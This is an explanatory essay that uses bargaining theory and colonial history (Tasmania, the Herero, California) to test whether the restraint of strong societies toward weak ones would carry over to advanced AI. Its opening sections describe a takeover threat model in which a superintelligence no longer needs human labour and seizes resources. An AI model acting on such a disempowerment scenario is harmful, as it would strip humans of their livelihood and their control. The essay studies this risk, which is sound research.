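# Why stronger and richer societies have not wiped out poorer ones, and whether the reasons would hold for advanced AI

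## The question and the explanations offered

Countries differ enormously in wealth and military strength, yet strong states today seldom conquer weak ones and almost never wipe out their people. Explanations for this restraint range from the profits of trade to decency. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take the survival of weak countries as evidence that an AI far more capable than humans would leave humans alone too. Whether that follows depends on which explanation is right and whether it would also restrain an AI.

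Output per head in the United States was $90,012 in 2025, according to *Gross domestic product per capita* (2026), a table from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Burundi* (2026) gives the World Bank's figure of about $234 for Burundi, so the average American produced about 385 times as much as the average Burundian. The ratio varies considerably by source. International Monetary Fund figures, as listed by Worldometer, put Burundi at $469, twice as high, and Yemen lowest at $418. Money also buys more in poor countries. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2026), which adjusts for the cost of living, puts average incomes in the poorest countries below $1,000 a year and those in rich countries more than 50 times higher.

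Military budgets differ even more. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), estimates that the United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, a third of the world's total of $2,887 billion. All of sub-Saharan Africa, excluding Djibouti, Eritrea and Sudan, spent $23.3 billion, which the United States spends in nine days. Somalia spent $199 million, less than two hours of American spending. Trading Economics' *Burundi Military Expenditure* puts Burundi's budget at $226.6 million, slightly more than two hours' worth. These comparisons use market exchange rates, which overstate the gap in fighting strength because a Somali soldier costs far less than an American one. Budgets also don't measure how hard a country would be to hold once its army had lost. Still, there is little doubt that the richer side could destroy the poorer one.

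Strong societies have sometimes destroyed weak ones. British colonisation nearly wiped out the Aboriginal people of Tasmania in the nineteenth century, and a German campaign killed most of the Herero in South-West Africa at the start of the twentieth. The question is therefore why this happened in some places and not others. A list of today's countries is by itself a poor guide to the answer, because it omits every people that did not survive to form one and so makes strong societies look less destructive than they have been.

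### The argument from today's power gaps

The question entered the AI debate partly through a few tweets by the economist Garett Jones. *AGI & War*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes them. Groups with vastly unequal power already live side by side, and Jones took this as a sign that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, need not bring "doom", meaning human extinction or something close to it. The post calls this argument reasonable and argues that the powerful could rob and kill but mostly trade, because trade is profitable and war is expensive, and that it is not obvious why even greater power would change either fact.

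The restraint of stronger societies is a reason to expect restraint from advanced AI only if its cause would also apply to AI. If rich countries spare poor ones because they want what poor people make, the pattern extends only to an AI that wants what people make. If they do so because they fear retaliation, it extends only to an AI that has something to fear.

An American and a Burundian eat roughly the same amount and have much the same abilities, while their countries differ in capital, schooling and organisation. The gap between humans and a superintelligence would include ability itself, so applying the evidence from states to it requires a large extrapolation. *AGI & War* rejects the optimistic conclusion on the ground that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy, would leave people with little economic value while resources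 remained worth having.

### Five explanations

The explanation closest to Jones's reasoning is that the people of poorer societies do useful labour. *AGI & War* observes that most of the value of production now goes to people, and a smaller part to natural resources and physical capital. An invader who killed the inhabitants would therefore destroy most of what made the country worth invading.

A separate explanation is that predation, meaning taking another group's land, goods or labour by force instead of trading for them, is expensive even against a weak victim. The post's example is Mexico, which the United States might defeat easily. But people are hard to control, and an occupation meant to extract value from Mexicans would destroy much of what they produce. The United States would also lose a trading partner.

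Nuclear deterrence adds the threat of unacceptable harm in return for an attack. It may explain relations among the nuclear powers and their allies well, but it explains less about the survival of Burundi, which has no nuclear weapons. Deterrence could protect such a country only indirectly, by making each great power wary of any war that might draw in another.

Norms are another possible explanation, especially the norm against conquest, the rule in law and practice since 1945 that states may not take territory by force. A government that breaks it risks sanctions, isolation or war with countries it never attacked.

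The last explanation is goodwill. Voters, soldiers and leaders in strong countries may simply not want to slaughter foreigners, whatever it would pay.

These explanations overlap. Deterrence and the norm against conquest both discourage predation by threatening the attacker with losses, which the victim inflicts in the first case and third parties inflict in the second. Useful labour reduces what an attacker can expect to seize. Goodwill differs from the others because it concerns what the strong party wants rather than what it would gain or lose. All five may operate at once among rich democracies, in which case their peaceful relations don't show which explanations matter. Cases where one was missing, or was nearly the only one present, are much more informative.

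### Comparative advantage and its hidden premise

The belief that trade benefits even a much stronger party rests on comparative advantage, the English economist David Ricardo's finding that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a worked example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He accepts Ricardo's result but argues that it does not make humans safe.

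In the imaginary country of Freedonia, 10 hotdogs take 6 hours to make and 15 buns take 4. In Sylvania each of those jobs takes 10 hours, so Freedonia is faster at both. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours to make them, and Sylvania needs 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50.

Both countries can gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Both therefore gain if Sylvania trades hotdogs to Freedonia for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns each. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, or 2 buns per hotdog.

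| | What it makes when trading | Hours without trade | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 60 buns, 15 hotdogs | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 45 hotdogs | 50 | 45 |

Each country still gets 30 hotdogs and 30 buns but works less. At this exchange rate, Sylvania saves five hours and Freedonia only one, about 4 per cent of its working time.

This arithmetic compares trade only with the absence of trade, and leaves out robbery. If Freedonia could force Sylvanians to work for it, it would have no reason to settle for the one hour that trade saves. It could make them spend the 50 hours they now use to feed themselves producing 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for Freedonia instead. Freedonians could then stop working altogether, but the Sylvanians would lose the food they now make in those hours.

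*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, points out that Ricardo's argument assumes each country owns itself and can decline to trade. In Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours to supply itself with one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Each trades only if it does better than it would alone. The reply then imagines an evil double of Ricardo, in whose model England's dictator conquers Portugal. The dictator would still put each country to the work for which it had the comparative advantage, because specialising still raises total output. But Portugal's outside option, the economists' term for what a party gets if there is no deal, would be death instead of self-sufficiency, and whether the Portuguese did well or badly would depend on the dictator's preferences.

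The two pieces disagree about where the trouble lies. Yudkowsky blames an assumption that everyone's labour simply goes on existing, and points to the European arrival in the Americas: the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. The reply answers that Ricardo's result does hold there. Europe could have grown richer by trading. It might have grown richer still by taking the land, and the theory has nothing to offer on that comparison. As a reading of Ricardo the reply seems right, but it leaves Yudkowsky's practical conclusion standing, since a gain from trade protects nobody if seizure brings a larger one. (Self-ownership may not be enough either: a free worker's wage can fall below upkeep, the cost of staying alive and able to work.)

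### The bargaining model of war

Comparing trading with taking requires an account of what the taker loses by fighting. The standard account is in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He asked why states ever fight, since war harms both sides and they should prefer a settlement that gives each what it could expect from the war without the damage.

In the model, war is a costly lottery. States A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A *a* and B *b*, so war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. State A prefers war to any share smaller than *p* − *a*, and B prefers war to any deal that gives A more than *p* + *b*. Because both costs are positive, there are always peaceful divisions between those two limits that both sides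 prefer to fighting. Fearon calls this set of divisions the bargaining range.

In Fearon's example, two equal parties divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

In an unequal version of this example, the prize is still 100, but the strong side would win a war with 95 per cent probability and suffer losses of 10. War is therefore worth 95 − 10 = 85 to the strong side. It will accept nothing less in a settlement, so the weak side can keep at most 15. Of that 15, 5 comes from the weak side's chance of winning and 10 from the strong side's wish to avoid the losses of war. The weak side may have to settle for less. If it would also suffer losses of 10, fighting is worth 5 − 10 = −5 to it, and it would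 rather hand over the entire prize than fight.

The most the weak side can get in a settlement is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, plus the strong side's cost of fighting. Both amounts shrink as the gap in power grows.

| Strong side's chance of winning | Its cost of fighting | War is worth to it | Most the weak side can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 95% | 10 | 85 | 15 |
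| 99% | 5 | 94 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 98.9 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In every row except the last, both sides still prefer some bargain to war, but the bargains get worse for the weaker side. In this model, a settlement is peaceful even if one side cannot survive on it. For example, a people that needs 20 of the 100 to feed itself would starve under any deal available in the second row. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to AI of roughly human-level power and excludes much stronger systems, because the losses from conflict dwindle as the disparity becomes extreme.

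Burundi keeps what it has partly because of how little an invader would gain. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning, so they are large whenever there is little to gain, even if the war would do little damage. Suppose that what an invader could carry off from a poor country is worth only 8 to it, against the same cost of 10. Even at a 95 per cent chance of victory, war is worth 7.6 − 10 = −2.4, so a threat to invade would not be credible. The weak country keeps everything, even without a serious army. Poverty cannot be the whole explanation, though. Monaco has the highest output per head on Worldometer's list, at $288,002, yet it remains independent beside France, which by SIPRI's count spent $68 billion on its military in 2025. Perhaps much of Monaco's income, unlike oil in the ground, would leave with the residents and firms that earn it.

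The same calculation covers most of the other explanations. A victim with nuclear weapons might raise the strong side's cost from 10 to 200, which would make a war for a prize of 100 worth −105. Sanctions and intervention by foreign armies also raise the cost, but by less.

The model also rests on assumptions that may not hold in real cases. Fearon assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the parties do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize finely enough, with side-payments if necessary. Even when these assumptions hold, bargaining can fail. If both sides in the $100 example feel certain of winning, each values war at $80 and no split will satisfy them both. Sharing information may not help, since each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. A deal can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later be able,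 and tempted, to break it. Fearon attributes preventive war, an attack now on a rival who is expected to be stronger later, to this problem, not to the shift in power itself.

Fearon also treats each state as a single actor, though he acknowledges that leaders may benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. This is a serious omission for colonial history. A settler who gains a farm while the treasury pays for the troops pays much less than the state does, and may want a war that would leave the state as a whole worse off.

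Goodwill matters so much in the table's last row because it is the one explanation that does not depend on the strong side's chances or expenses. Yudkowsky stresses its importance in answering people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting all the Sun's light would give up only that fraction by sparing the planet. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault does not give $77 to anyone who asks merely because he would not miss it. He would have to want to, and Yudkowsky thinks that whether an AI spared Earth would likewise depend almost entirely on whether it wanted to.

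A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's own estimate 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would be enough to keep everyone alive. If protecting people takes so little energy, an AI with even a faint preference for human survival might do it, provided that no stronger preference conflicted with it.

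## Extermination in Tasmania and German South-West Africa

If useful labour protects weak peoples, colonisers should have been most willing to destroy the peoples whose labour they did not want. Two colonies allow a rough test. In Tasmania, the British wanted grazing land and had convicts to work it. In German South-West Africa, now Namibia, settlers wanted the Herero people's land and cattle, but they also wanted Herero servants and herdsmen. Mass killing, meaning the deliberate killing of large numbers of defenceless people outside combat, took place in both colonies.

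### Sheep and convicts

British soldiers, convicts and free colonists settled Tasmania, then Van Diemen's Land, in 1803. For well over a decade they were few, and fighting with the Aboriginal inhabitants was infrequent. Sheep farming changed this. Madley (2004), in *Patterns of frontier genocide 1803–1910*, reports that the number of sheep grew from 54,600 in 1816 to 791,120 in 1828. The colonial population grew from 5,400 in 1820 to 18,128 in 1828. The government granted land to settlers until nearly 30 per cent of the island was pasture or farmland, much of it the Tasmanians' best hunting ground.

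Pasture gives its owner resource rents, which are income from land, oil, minerals and the like that continues whoever lives there. A settler therefore lost no wool if the Aboriginal inhabitants disappeared. The convict system supplied the shepherds and stock-keepers he needed. Clements (2013), in *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land*, notes that about 80 per cent of the war's colonial victims were labourers, the vast majority convicts or former convicts. Convicts let the stronger party use the land without needing the people who lived on it, and *AGI & War* expects AI workers to have the same role.

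Some colonists did want Aboriginal labour. On the coasts, according to Clements, sealers at first traded with Aboriginal bands and later abducted women and killed their relatives. Madley quotes a letter of 1815 describing how sealers kept these women as slaves to hunt and forage for them, and flogged those who disobeyed. Settlers took children as well, and by 1817 at least fifty were living in colonists' homes. Colonists wanted the captives for their work and, in the women's case, for sex. The kidnappings helped to start a war, because Aboriginal men took revenge. Demand for labour can make a people's destruction more likely if those who want workers find it easier to kidnap them than to hire them.

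### The Black War and the Black Line

The fighting between 1824 and 1831 later became known as the Black War. Aboriginal attacks rose from 20 in 1824 to 259 in 1830, as Clements writes in The Conversation's *Tasmania's Black War*, and killed 223 colonists in all. Colonists mostly ambushed Aboriginal camps at night. In his thesis, Clements argues that they killed at first out of a desire for sex and the thrill of killing, and later for revenge and self-preservation. The spread of sheep explains why so many armed men were living on Aboriginal hunting grounds, but it explains less well why individual colonists killed.

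In November 1828 the lieutenant-governor, George Arthur, declared martial law. He told settlers to use weapons only if other ways of driving Aboriginal people off had failed, but the declaration removed the legal penalty for killing them. In October 1830 he tried to clear all Aboriginal people from the settled districts. The National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line* describes how more than 2,200 soldiers, police, settlers and convicts, about a tenth of the colonial population, formed lines across the country and moved south for weeks, hoping to push the remaining bands onto a peninsula. They captured two people and killed two.

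The operation cost more than £30,000, about half the colony's revenue that year. Probably fewer than 300 Aboriginal people were left in the area, so the colony spent at least £100 for each person it hoped to catch. That expense did not prevent predation against a few hundred people with spears and clubs. One reason may be that the colony had to pay for the Line only once, while the land would produce wool for decades. The treasury also paid for the Line, while the settlers owned the sheep. Nobody had weighed the full cost in advance, and by 1830 Arthur was trying to end attacks that settlers had provoked by taking the land.

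### Exile, disease and the number of dead

George Augustus Robinson, whom Arthur had appointed as conciliator, travelled with Aboriginal companions and persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The museum says the Black Line helped by making them afraid to stay in the settled districts. Clements thinks the Line mattered little and that the last bands were still fighting only because nobody had yet offered them a chance to surrender.

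The government sent the survivors, about 200 people by the museum's count and 300 by Madley's, to Flinders Island in Bass Strait. Madley describes damp huts, bad water, too few blankets and a daily ration of a pound of salt meat and a pound and a half of flour. The settlement's surgeon warned in 1835 that cold and poor clothing were causing most of the deaths. The authorities changed almost nothing, and by 1847 only 46 of the exiles were alive. According to the encyclopedia article *Black War*, convicts did most of the settlement's work, so the government lost little labour when the exiles died.

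Historians disagree about how many people lived in Tasmania before the British came. Clements accepts an estimate of 3,000 to 4,000. He reports that Keith Windschuttle, who disputes many accounts of frontier killing, puts the number below 2,000. The museum allows for up to 15,000. *Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803–1871* (Taylor, 2023) gives 6,000, of whom just over 100 were living in exile by 1835.

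The share of deaths due to disease is even less certain. Clements estimates it for the east of the island, where most of the fighting took place. He starts with at least forty bands of about fifty people, or 2,000 in all, and assumes that disease, early violence and infertility from venereal infections had halved their number by 1824. About 100 people survived the war, which leaves 900 deaths. He attributes at most a third of these to disease, natural causes, fighting between bands and the hardships of the war, and the other 600 to colonists. Colonists could have killed as few as 400 people or as many as 1,000, and surviving records document only about 260 killings.

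Clements found no sign of an epidemic among the eastern bands during the war. Aboriginal witnesses did, however, tell of an earlier outbreak that had wiped out bands in the south, and in 1829 influenza killed more than half the people of Bruny Island within six months. By Clements's figures, the 600 wartime killings in the east were less than a fifth of the whole island's losses. He concludes that colonists probably did not kill most of the original inhabitants directly. According to *Black War*, Lyndall Ryan thinks that infectious diseases did not take hold until the late 1820s and that settler violence caused most of the earlier decline. Taylor's earlier abstract, *Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803-1876* (2019), calls the effect of disease possibly considerable but largely unknown, which seems the safest position.

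To the extent that disease killed the Tasmanians, their deaths are weaker evidence of what strong societies choose to do. But officials knew that conditions on Flinders Island were lethal and left them in place while pneumonia, influenza and tuberculosis killed people there, so those deaths cannot be put down to bad luck.

The Tasmanians did not die out, though the British declared them extinct in 1876. In the 2016 census, 23,580 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Clements traces today's community to the Bass Strait islands, where the sealers lived with Aboriginal women. Some of the community's ancestors were therefore women whom the sealers treated as slaves and kept alive partly for their work.

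### Why London did not stop it

The British government did not want the Tasmanians exterminated. So That We Remember's *July 30*, a web page that draws on Ryan's research, follows the letters from Sir George Murray, the secretary of state for the colonies, to Arthur. Murray blamed the settlers for the situation and feared that the whole people might soon be extinct. He warned that a policy of extermination, whether open or secret, would leave "an indelible stain" on the British government. After reading a report by Arthur's own committee, he added that occupying the island did not entitle the British to exterminate its people unless those people had been the first aggressors. (The report itself described an early British massacre, so they had not.)

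Murray's letters took months to arrive by sea, and the men doing the killing were mostly shepherds and stock-keepers in remote huts. Many killings were never reported to a magistrate, let alone to London. According to the museum, the authorities seldom properly punished white people for crimes that would have got an Aboriginal person hanged. Arthur also faced settlers who wanted harsher measures. So That We Remember's *February 26* quotes the director of the colony's largest company, who predicted a war of extermination if the killing of white workers went on, and a newspaper that called extermination the only remedy.

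The British government also did not reverse the land grants. Without them, there would have been much less to fight over. Murray objected to the killing, but stopping it would not have returned the hunting grounds. Arthur later regretted that the British had never made a treaty. He wrote in 1832 that compensation and proper protection could have prevented much of the harm.

Historians still disagree about how to judge these officials. Taylor's survey of the debate cites Henry Reynolds, who in 2001 presented evidence that the governors had humanitarian concerns as a reason to doubt that this was genocide. Taylor concludes that it was, because the British intentionally killed people, removed children and created conditions in which the survivors could not live, while describing their actions in humanitarian language. On either view, goodwill in London did not protect the Tasmanians, and it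 could have done so only if the government had controlled the men on the frontier and been willing to give up land.

### The war against the Herero

The Herero were cattle herders. By Madley's figures, there were 60,000 to 85,000 Herero and fewer than 5,000 Germans in the colony in 1904. Theodor Leutwein, the governor, wanted Herero land to pass gradually to whites. A colonial newspaper wrote in 1901 that the inhabitants must either become servants of the whites or withdraw. One missionary reported that settlers thought a native had a right to exist only so far as he was useful to them. This was the settlers' own version of the labour argument, and it did not protect anyone who refused to serve.

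At first the Germans acquired much of what they wanted through trade. Merchants sold goods on credit at high interest, and some left unordered goods in a village and charged the chief for them. Herero debtors paid in cattle and then in land. By 1902 settlers had acquired about half of the Herero's cattle through sales and confiscations, and by 1903 Europeans had bought more than a quarter of Herero land. That year the administration tried to curb the abuses by giving creditors twelve months to collect, after which it would no longer recognise the debts, and the traders rushed to seize what they could.

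The Herero rebelled in January 1904 and killed 123 Europeans, most of them civilian men. The Germans failed to defeat them quickly, and in June General Lothar von Trotha took command. His troops attacked the Herero at the Waterberg plateau in August. Most of the Herero broke through the German lines and fled towards the Omaheke desert, and Trotha stationed a line of troops 250 kilometres long to keep them from coming back. On 2 October he announced that his men would shoot every Herero within German borders, armed or not, and would no longer shelter women and children. Most of those who fled into the desert died of hunger and thirst, and about a thousand people reached British territory.

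Leutwein had objected that the colony needed the Herero as labourers and herdsmen. He wanted to break their political power, which did not require killing them all. According to Wikipedia's *Herero and Namaqua genocide*, he also complained to the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, that Trotha was intruding on civilian authority and ruining any chance of a political settlement. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, shared Trotha's aim of wiping out or expelling the whole nation, but he doubted the strategy and preferred to let the Herero surrender.

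Bülow urged Kaiser Wilhelm II to withdraw the order, arguing that it was unchristian, would damage Germany's reputation and would deprive the colony of workers. *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*, from German History in Documents and Images, also notes a public outcry in Germany. The Kaiser gave way in December.

It is hard to tell how much the need for labour contributed. Officials choose arguments that they expect to persuade, so we cannot tell from Bülow's list which one moved the Kaiser. In Tasmania, where there was no need for Aboriginal labour, concern for reputation and humanity had saved few people. This suggests that the need for labour made a difference, but the Kaiser was also able to countermand a general, whereas Murray had no such power over hundreds of shepherds acting on their own.

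Whatever its influence, the labour argument came too late for most of the Herero. Madley estimates that the Germans killed between 40,000 and 70,000 of them, and German History in Documents and Images puts the dead at about 80 per cent of the population. Trotha's task was to crush a rebellion, and the settlers would bear the loss if herdsmen were scarce afterwards. That may be why the need for workers had not prevented his order.

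### The camps

After the Kaiser revoked the order, the army collected the Herero who surrendered and put them in forced-labour camps. It also imprisoned the Nama, a people from the south of the colony who had started their own rebellion in October 1904. Madley gives these figures for deaths in the camps:

| Group | Prisoners | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark Island, over eight months | 1,795 | 1,032 | 57% |
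| One Herero railway gang | 528 | 148 | 28% |
| All camps, official German figures | 17,200 | 7,700 | 45% |

The railway figure comes from the testimony of one Herero headman, and the other two come from German officials. Another witness put the losses on Shark Island much higher, testifying that about 3,500 people went there and only 193 came back.

A government that had spared people for their labour might have fed them well enough to work. Madley thinks the Germans kept the camps lethal partly because they still wanted to destroy the Herero, and he cites a newspaper article in which Trotha said the aim was to destroy all rebellious tribes. There may also have been an economic reason, since the value of people's labour protects them only weakly when those who control them lose little when they die. A farmer who would struggle to replace a herdsman has a reason to pay for his upkeep. But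 the camps got prisoners from the army for free, and those in charge had little to gain from keeping a worker fit for the next ten years.

A larger share of the Herero survived than of the Tasmanians. Madley estimates that 15,000 to 20,000 Herero survived, though it is unclear whether he has subtracted the deaths in the camps. Depending on whether he has, and on the size of the original population, between a tenth and a third of the Herero lived through the war and its aftermath, compared with perhaps 2 to 6 per cent of the Tasmanians. By 2004 there were as many as 100,000 Herero in Namibia and neighbouring countries. The German government recognised the killings as genocide in 2021.

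The comparison fits the idea that demand for labour helps a people to survive, but other differences between the two cases could also explain the outcomes. There were at least ten times as many Herero as Tasmanians on most estimates, and the Herero were richer and better able to fight. Madley says the Germans treated them more carefully before the war because of their numbers and resources. Labour has only a small part in his account of the killing itself. He finds that in Tasmania, South-West Africa and California, whether or not the settlers wanted workers, they took land, the inhabitants fought back as guerrillas, and when an army or militia could not win quickly, it turned to extermination.

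Other evidence suggests that usefulness did matter to colonists. Adhikari, who has edited a book on genocide on settler frontiers, quotes an observer in northern Queensland who often heard that Aboriginal people were unwilling to work "and hence they are not fit to live". Colonists who talked this way might have spared people who worked for them. But being wanted for work could also be deadly. A review in The New York Review of Books of Andrés Reséndez's history of Native American slavery describes how the Spaniards who followed Columbus forced the Taíno of the Caribbean to dig for gold. Within a few decades the Taíno had almost vanished through overwork, hunger, violence and disease.

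### California before and after the gold rush

Before gold was discovered in California in 1848, ranchers there relied heavily on Native workers, many of them unfree. Blakemore, writing for History.com, notes that the gold was found on land belonging to John Sutter, whose empire depended on Native slave labour. Nearly 250,000 settlers then arrived between 1849 and 1851, according to Madley. They could do the work themselves, and they wanted the land. By 1873 the Native population had fallen from around 150,000 to 30,000, and Blakemore reports Madley's estimate that killings accounted for up to 16,000 of the deaths. This seems to strongly support the labour argument, since the people and the place were the same but the supply of other workers had changed.

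However, Native labour was still valuable after the newcomers arrived. News & Review's *A shameful past* calls bound Native labour critical to farmers in the 1850s, because a hired hand cost about $35 a month, and more at harvest. PBS's *Act for the Government and Protection of Indians* explains that an 1850 law let any white person accuse an unemployed Native person of vagrancy, which could lead to forced labour. Kidnappers also sold children. So demand for labour continued alongside the killing, but settlers wanted individuals they could take away and control, which gave them no reason to preserve the communities that occupied the land.

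The Yuki of northern California suffered from both. Madley describes how settlers took their women and children for work and sex, and killed the rest in raids. In 1859 settlers killed 240 Yuki in revenge for the death of one stallion. When army generals refused to join the war, the governor commissioned a militia under Walter Jarboe, who reported killing 283 men in about four months. The state legislature paid $9,347.39 towards his expenses, or about $33 for each man he admitted killing, slightly less than a farmhand's monthly wage. Jarboe probably left women and children out of his count, so the amount per person killed was probably lower. The Yuki population fell from at least 5,000 before the settlers came to 300 by 1864.

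### Trade with Native Americans

Europeans sometimes traded for what they wanted instead of taking it by force. In North America they bought furs and deerskins from Native hunters for about two centuries. Massachusetts at times accepted wampum, shell beads made by Native people, as legal currency, and colonists bought large tracts of land. Great inequality between societies therefore does not rule out trade. But for much of this period the difference in fighting strength was modest, because the traders were few and far from home, and the British and French each needed Native allies against the other.

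The fur trade also depended on Native skill. Native men knew the country and trapped the animals, Native women prepared the skins, and Europeans could not easily have replaced either. The trade declined when this work lost its value and the land gained value. Hunters killed too many beaver and deer, and in the 1830s and 1840s hatmakers switched from beaver felt to silk. Meanwhile, farmers moved west, and after 1815 Britain no longer backed Native nations against the United States. A need for trading partners protects them only while it lasts, which is a reason for caution about relying on an AI's early need for human workers if it could later do without them.

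Trade could also help the stronger side take land. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson recommended encouraging influential Native people to run up debts at government trading posts, so that they would be willing to give up land to pay what they owed. German merchants later acquired Herero land in much the same way. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, and over the following years the United States forced most of the Native nations of the Southeast to move west of the Mississippi.

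In the far north of Canada, where the land was too cold to farm, the Hudson's Bay Company went on buying furs from Native trappers into the twentieth century. Many of the trappers suffered from epidemics, hunger and debt. But few settlers wanted to live there, and nobody drove them out to make room for farms.

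## A model of when killing a population pays

In Tasmania and South-West Africa, colonisers took land that would keep its value without its inhabitants. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents an economic theory built around that kind of wealth. It models when a group that cares only about its own income would gain more by killing another group than by sharing with it or living off its work. This depends largely on how much of a country's income comes from resource rents and how much from labour.

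### The game

Two groups live in one country. Each year the country yields resource rents *R*, and each of its *N* people produces *b*, so total income is *R* + *bN*. The group in power announces how it will divide this income, and then each group decides whether to fight. If either does, the war destroys an amount *d*, and the winner takes power and whatever is left. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the population.

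The group in power can share with its opponents, exploit them by keeping them alive and giving them as little as it can, or kill them. *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer, 2019), a survey of economic research on atrocities, describes what the group gains and loses by killing. It gets the victims' share of all future income and rids itself of a rival that might one day take over and do the same to it. But it loses everything the victims would have produced.

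A weight δ between 0 and 1 measures how much the groups care about the future. If δ is 0.9, an income of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and an income of 1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Suppose first that the rulers' power is unlimited, so they can give as little and kill as many as they like. The ruling group has *Nj* members and the opposition has *Ni*. Peace depends on how much the rulers give up in a deal compared with how much the opposition's work is worth to them.

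If the opposition fights and wins, it gets what remains of this year's income, *R* + *bN* − *d*. It then kills the rulers and keeps *R* + *bNi* every year afterwards. Its chance of winning is *Ni*/*N*, so war is worth

(*Ni*/*N*) × [*R* + *bN* − *d* + δ(*R* + *bNi*)/(1 − δ)]

to the opposition, and it will not accept a deal worth less. Once it has put down its weapons, however, the rulers can break the deal, keep everything and kill their opponents. They would save the full value of the deal but lose the opposition's work from next year on, which is worth δ*bNi*/(1 − δ). They keep their word only if the work is worth more than the deal costs. Rearranged, that condition is

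*R* < (*d* − *bN*)(1 − δ) + δ*bNj*.

If rents are higher than this, the rulers have a commitment problem, because they would rather break any promise generous enough to prevent a rebellion.

Take two groups of 50 people, with δ = 0.9.

| Output per worker, *b* | Damage from war, *d* | Calculation | Peace requires rents below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | (50 − 100) × 0.1 + 0.9 × 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50 | (50 − 50) × 0.1 + 0.9 × 25 | 22.5 |
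| 0 | 50 | 50 × 0.1 + 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

With rents of 30 and *b* = 1, the opposition needs a deal worth 400 and its future work is worth 450, so the rulers share. If output per worker falls by half, the deal the opposition needs is worth 262.5 but its work is worth only 225, so the rulers do better by killing. Their choice changes because the opposition's labour has lost value faster than its claim on the rents, even though nobody has become more hateful or better armed.

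The damage a war would do protects a population less than one might expect. Doubling *d* from 50 to 100 raises the limit on rents by only 5, because the damage happens once and the rents come in every year.

The opposition can also fare badly in peace. When *b* is 0 and rents are below 5, the rents are worth less than 50 in total even if they last for ever, so a war costing 50 isn't worth fighting for either side. The opposition will therefore accept a deal that gives it nothing, and the rulers neither gain nor lose by letting it live.

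A game like this can have several stable outcomes, some of them peaceful. The one with the largest total income may involve war and mass killing, so the groups would not necessarily avoid violence by settling on it. Anderton and Brauer call this result disturbing.

### Why a fairness rule can make killing more likely

Real rulers usually face some limits. Foreign governments may insist that a ruler give a minority a minimum share of public money, or may threaten to intervene if the ruler kills too many people. Requiring a minimum share can put the minority in more danger, even though it sounds like a protection.

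The reason is easy to see in an earlier version of the model, *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010). There, the government collects both resource rents and taxes on people's work, and the rulers must give the other group at least a minimum share of the total. The minimum rises with the size of that group, and a fairness parameter between 0 and 1 sets how close it must come to an equal share per person.

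Suppose again that there are two groups of 50, and that the government receives 100, 40 from taxes and 60 from oil. Each group pays 20 of the tax. If the fairness parameter is 0.2, the rulers must give the other group 10. Killing that group would save them 10 and lose them 20 in taxes, so they have no reason to do it. If the parameter rises to 0.8, they must give the group 40. Killing it would then save them 40 and still lose them only 20. In general, killing the whole group pays when the fairness parameter is greater than the share of revenue that comes from taxes, here 0.4.

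The rule backfires because it gives people a claim on the oil money without protecting their lives. Esteban and colleagues think something similar happened in Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing and expelling civilians in 2003. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, its workers were unproductive, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections. Other governments seemed unlikely to intervene quickly. Estimates of the dead run from 70,000 to 400,000, in a region of about 6.5 million people. The case fits the model, but Esteban and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and we can't conclude from it that oil and elections mattered more than the rebellion already under way.

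A cap on killing works differently. In the 2010 version, killing a few people costs the rulers more in taxes than it saves, so they kill either as many as they can or nobody. With the same revenues and a fairness parameter of 0.5, killing all 50 would pay but killing fewer than 25 would not, so a credible threat to intervene after 20 deaths would save everyone. Anderton and Brauer report that in the 2015 version, tighter limits on killing can increase the incentive to kill, because surviving opponents may return to power and the rulers want fewer of them. In a later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016) conclude that judging either kind of limit requires considering a country's economy and social divisions.

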